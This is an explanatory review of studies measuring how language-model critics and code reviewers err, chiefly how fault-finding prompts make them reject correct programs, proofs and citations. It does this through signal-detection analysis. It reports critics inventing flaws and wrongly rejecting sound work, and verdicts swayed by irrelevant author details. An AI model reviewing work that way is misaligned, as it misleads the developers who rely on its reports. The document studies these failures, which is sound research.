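# Reliability and Bias of Language-Model Critics Prompted or Trained Only to Find Flaws

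## What is a fault-finding critic, and how is its reliability measured?

A language-model critic is a language model that examines work such as a program, proof, research paper or answer to a question, and reports problems in it, gives a verdict on it, or both. Software companies use critics to review code before it ships, and AI developers use them to check other models' output during training. A critic's reliability depends partly on its instructions and on the behaviour its training rewarded.

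Suppose a programmer needs a function that returns the average of a non-empty list of numbers. The function adds up the list and divides by its length, which is correct. If the programmer asks a critic "Is this correct?", the critic can answer yes. If the programmer types "Find the bugs" instead, "there are none" no longer seems to answer the request. The critic may report that the function crashes on an empty list or fails on text, even though it only has to handle non-empty lists of numbers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found similar complaints when it sorted the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Its categories include "Added Requirement" and "Imagined Runtime", the second for speculation about crashes that nothing in the code supports.

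### One-sided critics and balanced reviewers

A one-sided critic is prompted or trained only to find faults, so it gains nothing by recognising correct work. A balanced reviewer is also told to recognise correct work, or rewarded for doing so. The two have much the same job on faulty work, but on a flawless proof a one-sided critic can follow its instructions or earn its reward only by reporting something false or trivial.

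Either the prompt or the training reward can make a critic one-sided, and the remedy depends on which. A prompt applies to one request, and the user can rewrite it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the code reviewer that OpenAI trained for its programming tool Codex. In some guidelines they tell it to report only serious faults it is certain of, and in others to report "as many findings as possible". The mix of real and spurious findings changes accordingly.

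A one-sided reward acts earlier, during training. The developer rewards the model for each fault it reports, but doesn't reward it for passing sound work or penalize it for a false report. Any resulting bias is in the model's weights, so it may still affect the answer when a user later asks a neutral question. Developers sometimes accept such a bias on purpose. Trębacz and colleagues regard over-sensitivity as tolerable in the automated checks that grade a model's code during training, where the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible. For a reviewer whose comments go to people, they want the priority to be avoiding false reports, and they warn against using a single checker for both jobs.

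Neutral wording is harder to write than one might expect. Jin and Chen's simplest prompt is a yes-or-no question, "Does the code meet the requirement?" In *RTLReviewBench*, a test of models that review hardware designs, Mahmud (2026) asks the model whether a design is consistent with its specification and lets it abstain. But the same prompt includes the warning "Do not assume that syntactically valid code is functionally correct," with no matching warning against assuming that unfamiliar code is wrong.

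### Why people want critics that look for faults

Human checking does not keep pace with what models produce. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 people and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company, and finds that AI-assisted coding had increased the burden on code reviewers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that AI tools bring large gains in writing code, but human work later in the process limits the gain in released software. Across four app marketplaces, it finds moderately more new apps and no rise in total usage. An obvious response is to have a critic model read everything, and OpenAI already runs one on every proposed code change within the company. But people in Murphy-Hill's study who used AI review did not report less difficulty in keeping up, which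 suggests that a critic alone is not enough. This is only a correlation, and it could also arise if the most overloaded teams adopted AI review first.

The other attraction is that refuting a claim can be easier than confirming it. One input that produces a wrong answer is enough to show that a program is faulty, but showing that it is correct takes more than any single input. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) identify a similar idea as the key hypothesis behind debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two models argue before a weaker judge. The hypothesis is that in many domains it may be easier to point out a flaw in a false statement than to verify a true one directly. Trębacz and colleagues apply the argument to programming, where writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting a proposed change usually takes a few targeted checks.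 Some direct evidence also suggests that critiques help people. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues recount, evaluators who saw model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they found unaided. OpenAI's CriticGPT of 2024, a model trained to criticise code, was also meant to help people find flaws.

However, the asymmetry holds only where a fault exists. Correct work has no counterexample to find, so a critic that finds nothing faces the harder task of judging whether it has searched enough. We can therefore infer a good deal from the argument for fault-finding about how critics might perform on faulty work, but almost nothing about how they will behave on sound work.

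### Two errors, and why one rate is never enough

A critic can make two kinds of error. It can judge correct work faulty, which is called a false rejection or false alarm, or judge faulty work correct, which is called a false acceptance or missed error. Papers label these errors differently. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive answer, so a false rejection appears in their tables as a false negative. Mahmud treats "buggy" as the positive answer, so the same error is a false positive.

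The false-rejection rate is the share of correct items that a critic rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of faulty items that it accepts. A program can bring either rate to zero without examining its input, by printing "correct" every time for the first or "faulty" every time for the second. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) point out in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* that a checker whose false-rejection rate falls may have become better at telling good work from bad, or may merely object less readily, and that the rate alone cannot distinguish the two. They treat a detection rate on faulty work as the minimum needed to interpret any such change.

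The two rates can also hide cases where a critic rejects faulty work for a bad reason. The critic may report an invented flaw, which does not exist in the work, or a nitpick, which is real but too minor to matter for the task. If a program has a wrong loop bound and the critic objects to a legal variable declaration instead, the rejection still counts as a success when testers score only verdicts. Mahmud notes that a reviewer that rejects most code will also "catch" most bugs in this way. Some testers therefore check the stated reasons. Recchia and colleagues had experts mark the specific errors in flawed solutions so that testers can compare a critique with the actual flaw. Others use meta-verification, in which a person or a model checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the critic's verdict.

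### Matched pairs

A fair test needs correct and faulty work that differ only in the fault. If the faulty programs came from students and the correct ones from a textbook, a critic could score well by recognising the textbook's tidy style. If the correct programs were also longer and more intricate than the faulty ones, the critic's false rejections would partly reflect its trouble with long programs, and nobody could tell by how much.

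Matched pairs remove the difficulty by giving each task two versions. Mahmud's benchmark has 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The two modules in a pair answer the same specification, have the same interface and both compile, but in simulation one passes its test and the other fails. Mahmud removes file names and comments that hint at the answer and shows the reviewer one module at a time. This keeps the test close to real review, where the reviewer has no correct version for comparison. The pairs also allow a stricter score, pair accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the reviewer judges both modules correctly. A reviewer that rejects every module gets an ordinary accuracy of 50% but a pair accuracy of zero. Because the test includes both versions, Mahmud could also see that most of the models' errors were rejections of correct modules.

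Jin and Chen similarly pair correct and buggy versions of more than 700 short Python tasks. Mazaheri and Mazaheri use 929 correct solutions to mathematical problems and 929 faulty solutions to different problems. Both sets draw on the same sources in the same proportions, which balances the two groups but doesn't hold each task fixed.

Pairing does not help when the label is wrong. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated Jin and Chen's study and found that the released test code for one of its benchmarks defined its checks without running them, so any program that loaded would pass. Farrag audited the labels, but a later search found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. When the models gave only a verdict, they rejected 10.6% of the programs that the audit had labelled correct, and this figure fell to 3.7% after the labels were corrected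 again. Much of the apparent false rejection was therefore correct rejection of defective code. The 3.7% figure is probably somewhat too low, because Farrag looked hardest for defects in programs that at least one model had rejected. Mahmud had the reverse problem, in that six modules labelled buggy were functionally sound and accounted for half of all the apparent misses until Mahmud removed them.

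### Precision, base rate and calibration

Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. It is the figure that matters most to whoever reads the reports. It depends on both the critic and the base rate, which is the share of the reviewed work that is faulty.

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 pieces of work, 100 of them faulty, and flags 98% of the faulty pieces and 15% of the correct ones. For simplicity, each flag counts as one reported problem, which is real if the piece is faulty. The critic then raises 98 true flags and 135 false ones (15% of 900), so its precision is 98 out of 233, or 42%. A developer who opens one of these reports is more likely to find a false alarm than a real fault, even though the critic catches 98% of the faulty work and passes 85% of the correct work.

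In general, if b is the base rate, H the share of faulty work that the critic flags and F the share of correct work that it flags, then

precision = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F).

For the same critic, precision rises to 87% if half the work is faulty and falls to 6% if one piece in a hundred is. A benchmark of matched pairs has a base rate of 50% by construction, so precision measured on it is a poor guide to precision on a codebase in which most changes are fine. H and F change much less from one mix to another, provided that the work is of a similar kind and the critic does not adjust to the mix. For instance, at the rates Farrag measured for bare verdicts with corrected labels, 100 submissions with 10 buggy ones would produce about ten true flags and three false ones.

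How much precision a user needs depends on the benefits and drawbacks of showing a finding. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a finding is worth showing if the probability that it is correct, times the benefit it brings, exceeds the effort of having a person verify it plus the probability that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm does. Even a correct finding can therefore have negative value, and their example is a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

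Calibration is the agreement between a critic's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated critic attaches 90% confidence to a hundred findings, about ninety of them are real. Good calibration would let a user discard the doubtful reports and keep the rest. But calibration also depends on the base rate of faults. Suppose the critic above states 87% confidence each time it flags something. That is accurate on a benchmark where half the items are faulty. On work where a tenth of the items are faulty, the same critic is badly overconfident, because only 42% of its flags are real.

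### Sensitivity and criterion

H and F usually rise and fall together, because a critic that objects on less evidence will flag more faulty work and more correct work. Signal detection theory offers a way to find out whether a change in the two rates reflects a better ability to tell faulty work from correct work or only a greater readiness to object.

In the theory, each piece of work gives the critic some amount of evidence that a fault is present. Faulty work tends to give more than correct work, but the amounts overlap. They form two bell curves of equal width, with correct work on the left and faulty work on the right. The critic objects whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the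 peaks. A negative c means the threshold is nearer the peak for correct work, so the critic objects more readily.

Both quantities follow from the two observed rates. Put the midpoint at zero, so that the peaks lie at −d′/2 and +d′/2, and let z be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The share of faulty work above the threshold then satisfies z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the share of correct work above it satisfies z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the first formula, and adding them gives the second:

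d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of formulas to study when models decide to act. A positive c means a bias against acting in that study, and a bias against objecting when the formulas are applied to a critic.

For the critic in the example, z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.15) is about −1.04, so d′ is about 3.09 and c is about −0.51. The critic discriminates well but leans towards objecting. If the threshold moves to the midpoint and d′ stays the same, H becomes about 94% and F about 6%. Out of the same 1,000 pieces, the critic then raises about 94 true flags and 55 false ones, and precision is 63%.

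This also calls for caution about a common kind of claim. Suppose a team starts with the critic at c = 0, rewrites the prompt and reports that the new version catches 98 faults where the old one caught 94. There are at least three possible explanations for that increase.

| Critic | Faults caught (of 100) | False flags (of 900) | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 94 | 55 | 63% | 3.09 | 0 |
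| After: same discrimination, readier to object | 98 | 135 | 42% | 3.09 | −0.51 |
| After: better discrimination | 98 | 55 | 64% | 3.60 | −0.25 |
| After: worse discrimination | 98 | 270 | 27% | 2.58 | −0.76 |

The critic catches more bugs in all three cases, including the one in which it has become worse at telling good work from bad. Only the count of false flags distinguishes them. A critic that flags more readily may still be the right choice where missing a fault has serious consequences. In the second row, the team finds four more faults but gets 80 more false flags, about 20 for each extra fault. That could be worthwhile for pacemaker software but not for a website's colour settings.

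Real critics' thresholds for rejecting work do shift in this way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error, with the evidence of the error always in view. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had checked its work. The models rejected 39% of correct recommendations when there was no account and 60% when there was a detailed one, while rejecting 99% to 100% of faulty ones in both cases. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 because the models had become more inclined to reject (c went from −0.94 to −1.59), not because they had become worse at telling faulty recommendations from correct ones (d′ was 2.42 before and 2.66 after). At these rejection rates, the detailed account would be worth including only if a missed error were about fifteen times as harmful as a false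 alarm.

A single score can also hide differences between models. Dong and colleagues describe two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a software tool. One rarely called it, even where it should have, and the other called it on most examples. The area under the ROC curve is a standard summary of discrimination across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show which threshold a model actually uses. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models can therefore have the same area but very different criteria.

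The formulas have limits that matter when the values being compared are close. If a critic flags every faulty item, z(H) is infinite, and the tester has to adjust the rates slightly before computing d′ or c. Chen and colleagues make this adjustment, but their hit rates are so close to 100% that their small changes in d′ deserve little weight. If the bell curves differ in width, a shift in the threshold alone can also look like a change in d′. Finally, a test of the same data is half as sensitive to a change in d′ as to a change in c, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri acknowledge of their own results, so a small study that finds a change only in the criterion may have missed a change in d′.

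Still, the separation between the criterion and d′ holds up fairly well in language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports experiments that tried to change how readily models gave a particular answer. In the 14 comparisons where no rate was at an extreme, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three. Changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average, more than the gap between the two thresholds in the worked example. The paper concludes that a criterion belongs to the model together with its prompt, so a value of c reported without the prompt's wording cannot be attributed to the model.

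## Do stricter instructions make a critic more accurate or only readier to object?

Stricter instructions mostly make a critic readier to object. When experimenters keep the reviewed work the same and change only the surrounding prompt, the share of correct work that critics reject can change by ten percentage points or more, while d′, which measures how well they distinguish correct work from flawed work, usually changes much less. A few prompts have also raised d′, but these told the critic what to check rather than telling it to be hard to please.

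### Telling a critic to be strict or lenient

Mazaheri and Mazaheri took their mathematical solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which people have checked every step. They asked the model for each verdict eight times, with some randomness in its answers. If they had taken only its most likely answer, they would have missed a rise from 30% to 40% in how often it rejected a solution, because that answer would still have been "correct".

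A screening test before the main experiment tried three additions to the prompt on five models: a plain restatement of the task, a strongly worded demand for strictness, and a strongly worded request for leniency. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B normally rejected about 23% of correct solutions, and the demand for strictness raised this false rejection rate by 12.3 percentage points. But the plain restatement alone raised it by 6.8 points, so strictness may account for only about half of the increase.

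Asking for leniency lowered the false rejection rate by 13.9 points on Ministral-3-14B, which otherwise rejected 69% of correct solutions. It lowered the rate by 4.1 points on a second Qwen model and by 1.8 points on the first, though the 1.8-point drop is too small to distinguish from chance. Two Gemma models responded to none of the three additions. The effect of "be strict" therefore depends heavily on the model, and it may have no effect on some. Because the screen reports only false rejections, we can't tell whether the strict instruction also helped the first Qwen model catch more errors.

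### A finished repair makes some critics more lenient

The main experiment dropped explicit instructions about strictness and instead varied the conversation before the request to judge a new solution. In one condition, the model had already checked a different solution and then answered a request to repair it. In the comparison condition, it had completed an equally long exchange unrelated to checking. The request was byte-for-byte identical in both conditions.

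The earlier audit and repair lowered false rejection by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it had about twice the effect of the explicit request for leniency. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded the two Gemma models from this result because those models did not respond to framing. On one of them, false rejection rose by 1.6 points.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran the same conditions on the 929 faulty solutions to test whether the critics had improved. The criterion (c) moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and 13 of those shifts remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No gain in discrimination (d′) remained significant, but 13 of the 15 estimates were positive, so a small gain is possible. Ministral, for example, rejected 96.9% of faulty solutions and 69.1% of correct ones with no earlier exchange, and 95.7%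 and 62.6% after the audit and repair. Its d′ was 1.37 without the earlier exchange and 1.40 with it, while c rose from −1.18 to −1.02.

To check whether the extra leniency was an improvement, one of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false rejections. In 41 cases the objection was wrong. Another eight were defensible on a stricter reading of the solution, and one pointed to a probable mistake in the human label. One typical response included both a concession that a multiplication was right and the objection that "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent". None of the 21 complaints about arithmetic or algebra was defensible, and complaints of those two types account for 97% of the reduction in false rejections on that model. So the earlier exchange seems to have suppressed mostly invented flaws. This is one reader's judgement of one model's output under one wording, but the margin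 is large.

A model that rejects 69% of correct work can benefit a lot from leniency. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri let the two Qwen models reason before answering, the rate of false rejection without any earlier exchange fell from 18.5% to 6.3% for one model and from 23.2% to 5.9% for the other. The audit and repair still shifted the criterion but no longer detectably improved balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items rejected and the share of correct items accepted.

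Exchanges in which Ministral had corrected a faulty solution lowered its false rejection rate by a further 4 to 6 points, depending on the wording, though one might expect a critic that has just found an error to become more suspicious. The other two models did not show this drop consistently.

### Asking for violations instead of compliance

Security review allows a more direct comparison between a neutral request and a request for faults. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable pieces of C or C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts, and varied only the text around the code. In one prompt, they asked neutrally whether the code was safe or vulnerable. In a second, they asked the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and in a third, to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines". The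 table gives the results for four of the models, with d′ calculated from their rates.

| Model | Neutral: vulnerable / harmless code flagged | "Verify" | "Identify violations" | d′, neutral → violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39% / 38% | 45% / 44% | 76% / 75% | 0.03 → 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% / 28% | 43% / 45% | 65% / 64% | 0.14 → 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52% / 49% | 38% / 38% | 68% / 64% | 0.07 → 0.11 |
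| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% / 80% | 91% / 87% | 97% / 94% | 0.55 → 0.27 |

Asking for violations nearly doubled the share of vulnerable code that Qwen flagged, but under every prompt Qwen flagged harmless code almost as often as vulnerable code. Across all the context changes Shahriar and colleagues tried on this code, each extra percentage point of recall (the share of vulnerable code flagged) came with an extra 0.994 points of false rejection (the share of harmless code flagged). Precision stayed close to 50%, the share of the test code that was vulnerable, so a flag was almost no evidence of a vulnerability.

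These models could barely tell the two kinds of code apart to begin with, and when d′ is near zero, any shift in the threshold must move both rates together. The experiment therefore shows that asking for violations does not give a model an ability to discriminate that it lacks. It is a weaker test of how asking for violations affects a capable critic. Gemini, which had the highest d′ under the neutral prompt, lost about half of it, as its false rejection rate rose 14 points and its recall rose 5.

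Warning the models that a missed vulnerability could lead to a security breach barely changed average recall compared with the neutral prompt, but a sentence about the benefits of correctly identifying safe code lowered it by 25 points. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security review with the danger of missing something, so the warning adds little, whereas a reason to pass safe code is new to them.

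Irrelevant details about the author also changed how often Llama 3.3 flagged code. It flagged 39% of vulnerable code and 35% of harmless code when the prompt attributed the code to a long-time contributor known for making software faster. It flagged 85% and 80% when the prompt attributed the code to a newcomer whose earlier contribution had been rejected as inefficient.

In some of the additional catches, the critic had not found the actual flaw. Unusually, GPT-5.2 became more suspicious when told that a principal security engineer had written the code. It now judged nine programs vulnerable that it had wrongly passed under the neutral prompt. It identified the actual vulnerability in two of them and was partly right in two more, but its explanation was clearly wrong in the other five. One program could crash if its input contained duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 reported a problem with a pointer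 that did not exist. The sample is very small, though, and the prompt limited explanations to ten words.

### Stricter rules and longer prompts

Some stricter instructions change the standard the critic is asked to apply. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions are safe or unsafe under a written safety policy. The strict and lenient versions of the policy covered the same risks, but the strict one might prohibit "any violation" where the lenient one prohibited only "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the model. Of the 516 verdicts that changed across five models, 515 went from unsafe to safe.

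The policy defines the right answer, and some verdicts should change with it, so a changed verdict is not in itself a failure. The percentages also overstate the effect in ordinary use. Ambiguous cases make up about a tenth of the benchmark, but Weng and colleagues deliberately made them a much larger share of their sample.

Their other results are harder to justify. They rewrote the policy in ways that three human annotators unanimously judged equivalent. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than running the same prompt again. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and audit timestamps changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, as though official-looking text implied a stricter standard. The results for GPT-5.6-sol are encouraging, though it was the only frontier model in the study. It showed no excess changes under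 the equivalent rewrites but still changed 59% of its verdicts when the policy became lenient.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check whether citations are genuine, found that a single change in the prompt's wording could move the false-rejection rate by 10 to 37 points. It therefore treats its absolute rates as specific to the prompt.

A longer prompt can make a critic stricter even without an instruction to be strict. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared 60 designs for a judge that decides whether an answer to a difficult question matches a verified reference answer. The designs combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. The shortest prompt had only a minimal instruction, and the longest added classification principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

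Longer prompts made the judges stricter but barely changed their accuracy. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Accuracy averaged 96.5% across all designs, which is about 21 errors on the 600 items. At that accuracy, the change in leniency corresponds to going from about 17 false acceptances and 4 false rejections to about 11 and 10.

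The accuracy figure is somewhat inflated, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the correct label from the judges' own majority wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed. The task is also easier than most reviewing, since the judge is given the right answer. The choice of model affected leniency more than the prompt did. On items where nearly all designs agreed, none of the errors by three models were false acceptances, while all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were. A team that wants a stricter judge might do better to try another model before writing a longer prompt.

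### Sceptical graders of mathematical proofs

Proofs are a good test of strict instructions because a grader can nearly always ask for more justification. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models grade Olympiad-level proofs that human experts had already marked. On two of the three datasets, a proof counted as correct only if the experts had given it full marks, which should favour a strict grader.

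Naik and colleagues' standard prompt asks for an analysis and a verdict, and defines a correct solution as one that is logically sound and reaches the right answer. A stricter prompt, GIMO, requires the model to evaluate the proof step by step. With GIMO, most models accepted almost no incorrect proofs, but they rejected many more correct ones. The largest drop in balanced accuracy was 27.3%, for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The researchers suggest that a model working step by step may overlook how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent local gap.

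They then used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to search for prompts that would help an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, find the errors in 140 faulty proofs. The search's only goal was to find errors, and the resulting prompts reflect that. "Strict Grader" tells the model to act as a grader who "pretends not to know much math" and never fills gaps in the argument. "Extreme Skeptic" makes "incorrect" the default verdict and tells the model to reject a proof if it has any doubt about any step.

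The strict prompts all caught more faulty proofs than the standard prompt, but false rejection reached 37.3% with the error-hunting prompts. Even the most severe prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", led the model to the actual error in only 108 of the 140 faulty proofs. Naik and colleagues judged the prompts too strict to use on their own.

A second search did better because Claude Code this time had to maximise balanced accuracy, which also depends on accepting correct proofs. The best procedure combined 12 separate calls to the model and accepted a proof if at least eight of them did. GPT-OSS-120B then wrongly rejected about 14% of correct proofs and accepted about 14% of faulty ones. Both rates were lower than with its ordinary prompt, so d′ must have risen, to about 2.2.

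The new set still included a sceptical prompt, but this one told the model to look for real flaws rather than nitpicks, and to accept small gaps that a reasonable mathematician would accept. Better wording alone did not produce the gain. Several different checks with separate votes discriminated better than a single prompt that merged all the instructions, which performed about as well as the ordinary prompt. They also discriminated better than the best single prompt run 12 times.

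### Prompts that name the check

The best evidence that a single prompt can raise d′ comes from law. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) asked 14 model configurations whether a cited court case supported a claim. In the hardest examples, Verma changed only the page number, so the citation pointed to the right case but the wrong page. Models often accepted these citations because the page was about the right subject. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page as support for a verbatim quotation, the quotation was absent from that page 92% of the time.

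Verma therefore wrote a prompt to address this failure, with instructions to check whether quoted words appear on the page and whether the page supports the specific claim, and not to assert that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page on the right topic. With this prompt, the models caught 6.5 to 35.5 percentage points more of the wrong pages, but also rejected 1.0 to 24.7 points more of the valid citations. The d′ values in the table are calculated from Verma's rates.

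| Model and documents | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, court opinions | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 1.39 → 1.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, legal briefs | 54.0% → 77.3% | 5.4% → 7.1% | 1.71 → 2.22 |
| GPT-5.4, legal briefs | 64.0% → 91.0% | 14.6% → 24.2% | 1.41 → 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, court opinions | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 1.41 → 1.12 |
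| Gemini 2.5 Flash, legal briefs | 74.8% → 91.0% | 12.0% → 36.7% | 1.84 → 1.68 |

Verma's conclusion that the prompt made models more sceptical and not more selective seems too pessimistic. The same calculation for all 14 configurations on both kinds of document gives a higher d′ with the prompt in 23 of 28 comparisons. The average gain was about 0.1 on court opinions and 0.3 on briefs. But the criterion moved more, shifting towards rejection by about 0.4 on opinions and 0.5 on briefs, so most of the change was a greater readiness to object. The smaller gains in d′ deserve little weight, partly because the wrong-page examples include only citations with a page reference, while the false rejections come from all valid citations.

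The prompt probably helped because it directed the models to evidence they had but were not using, which a bare demand for strictness does not do. Chen and colleagues found something similar with critics that judged a recommended restaurant from customer reviews. Labeling each review with the restaurant it described cut the false rejection rate from 58% to 30% on one model and from 96% to 65% on another, in the condition with the most elaborate account of the assistant's checks. The critics still caught nearly all the planted errors. About 60% of the false rejections without labels had cited the inability to match reviews to restaurants, and that complaint disappeared when the labels were added.

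More reasoning can also help a critic catch errors without making it reject more valid citations. On court opinions, raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort under Verma's original prompt increased the share of wrong pages it caught from 48.5% to 59.8%, while the share of valid citations it rejected fell from 15.6% to 13.1%. With the new prompt at the lower effort setting, it caught 66.3% of wrong pages but rejected 22.6% of valid citations.

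Whether Verma's prompt is worth using depends on the model. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 citations in court opinions, of which 50 point to the wrong page. With the new prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about 26 of the 50 instead of 18 and raise about 48 false alarms instead of 39, so its precision would rise from 32% to 35%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch about 39 instead of 30, but its false alarms would rise from 113 to 346, and its precision would fall from 21% to 10%.

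## What changes when the reviewer must also explain and repair the fault?

A verdict alone is of limited use to a programmer, who also needs to know where the fault is and how to repair it. In Jin and Chen's test of five models, asking for an explanation and a fix along with the verdict raised the average share of correct programs rejected from 41.9% to 60.7%. Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models in November 2026 and found a much smaller rise. Farrag also found real bugs in many of the supposedly correct programs.

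### Three prompts for the same programs

Jin and Chen's pairs of correct and buggy Python functions come from three public benchmarks: 533 pairs from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), 164 from HumanEval and 40 from QuixBugs. In every prompt, the model must judge whether one function meets a written requirement. The verdict-only prompt requires nothing else. With the explain prompt, the model must also give a brief reason, whether it answers yes or no. With the explain-and-fix prompt, it must give an explanation and then corrected code, but only "if your answer was NO".

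Two of the three steps in the explain-and-fix prompt apply only to faulty code, which may suggest that a fault is likely. The prompt does not make the model a fully one-sided critic, however, because a model that answers yes has completed the task. The imbalance can explain only part of the rise in false rejection, because about half of that rise had already occurred with the even-handed explain prompt, which brought the rate to 51.0%. Prompt length may also contribute, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges became stricter with longer prompts. Explaining is a less likely cause, because the models had to give the verdict first. Repair does not always make a critic stricter, since Mazaheri and Mazaheri's models became more lenient after completing a repair in an earlier exchange.

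False acceptance fell from 11.5% with the verdict-only prompt to 7.9% with explain-and-fix, so the models caught more bugs. But the averages imply that the criterion moved from −0.50 to −0.84 and d′ fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, meaning the models became more likely to reject programs and, if anything, slightly worse at telling good ones from bad. These figures are rough because they pool very different models. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o's false rejections on MBPP rose from 184 to 451 while its false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none, which is at least 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false-rejection rate on the same programs rose only from 58.5% to 62.3%.

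Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, had already reported the effect in three models, though only on correct code. They had also tried prompts without the fix step. The exact rates are not very stable, since the 2026 study reports Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval with the explain-and-fix prompt as 36% in one table and 46% in another.

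Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons behind 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14% it added a requirement that the task did not contain, in 13% it alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" instead of "at most", and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about speed or style were rare, so if the programs were really correct, the model was mostly inventing flaws rather than nitpicking.

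### Many of the "correct" programs had bugs

The released test code for the MBPP benchmark never ran its checks, so all 533 supposedly correct entries passed, as did 252 buggy programs. When Farrag made the checks run, 507 of the supposedly correct entries passed and none of the buggy programs did.

The benchmark's 533 pairs also cover only 91 distinct tasks, so each correct program appears about six times. Eight programs labeled correct failed stronger tests. They account for 46 entries, so a reviewer who rightly rejected one of them would lose marks several times. Of the 528 distinct programs labeled buggy, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the explain-and-fix prompt instructs the reviewer to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them were identical to an apparently correct program.

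HumanEval's faults had been public for years. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reported defects in 18 of its reference solutions, or 11% of the problems. One of these solutions is supposed to check whether a date is valid, but it rejects 31 December 1999.

Farrag ran the programs against the strongest public tests available, removed programs with doubtful labels and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. The resulting set had 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. The models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs with the verdict-only prompt, 14.0% with the explain prompt and 16.0% with the explain-and-fix prompt. The rise from verdict-only to explain-and-fix was 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 6.7. Before the main run, Farrag had chosen five points as the smallest change that would matter in practice. The interval includes values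 below five, so it is unclear whether the rise is that large.

However, stronger tests can still miss a defect. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The supposedly correct program passed the audit even though it returns 6 for an input of 7, and 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

Farrag therefore examined all 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt. Of these, 77 had real defects, including 38 that earlier checks had already exposed. Another 29 had ambiguous requirements, and Farrag found no defect in 23. For 29 of the 39 newly confirmed defects, at least one model that rejected the program had named the actual fault.

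After this second correction, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs with the verdict-only prompt and 5.9% with explain-and-fix, a rise of only 2.2 points. Some of the newly found defects are debatable because they appear only at numeric limits, such as when a Java integer overflows. If programs with only that kind of defect count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

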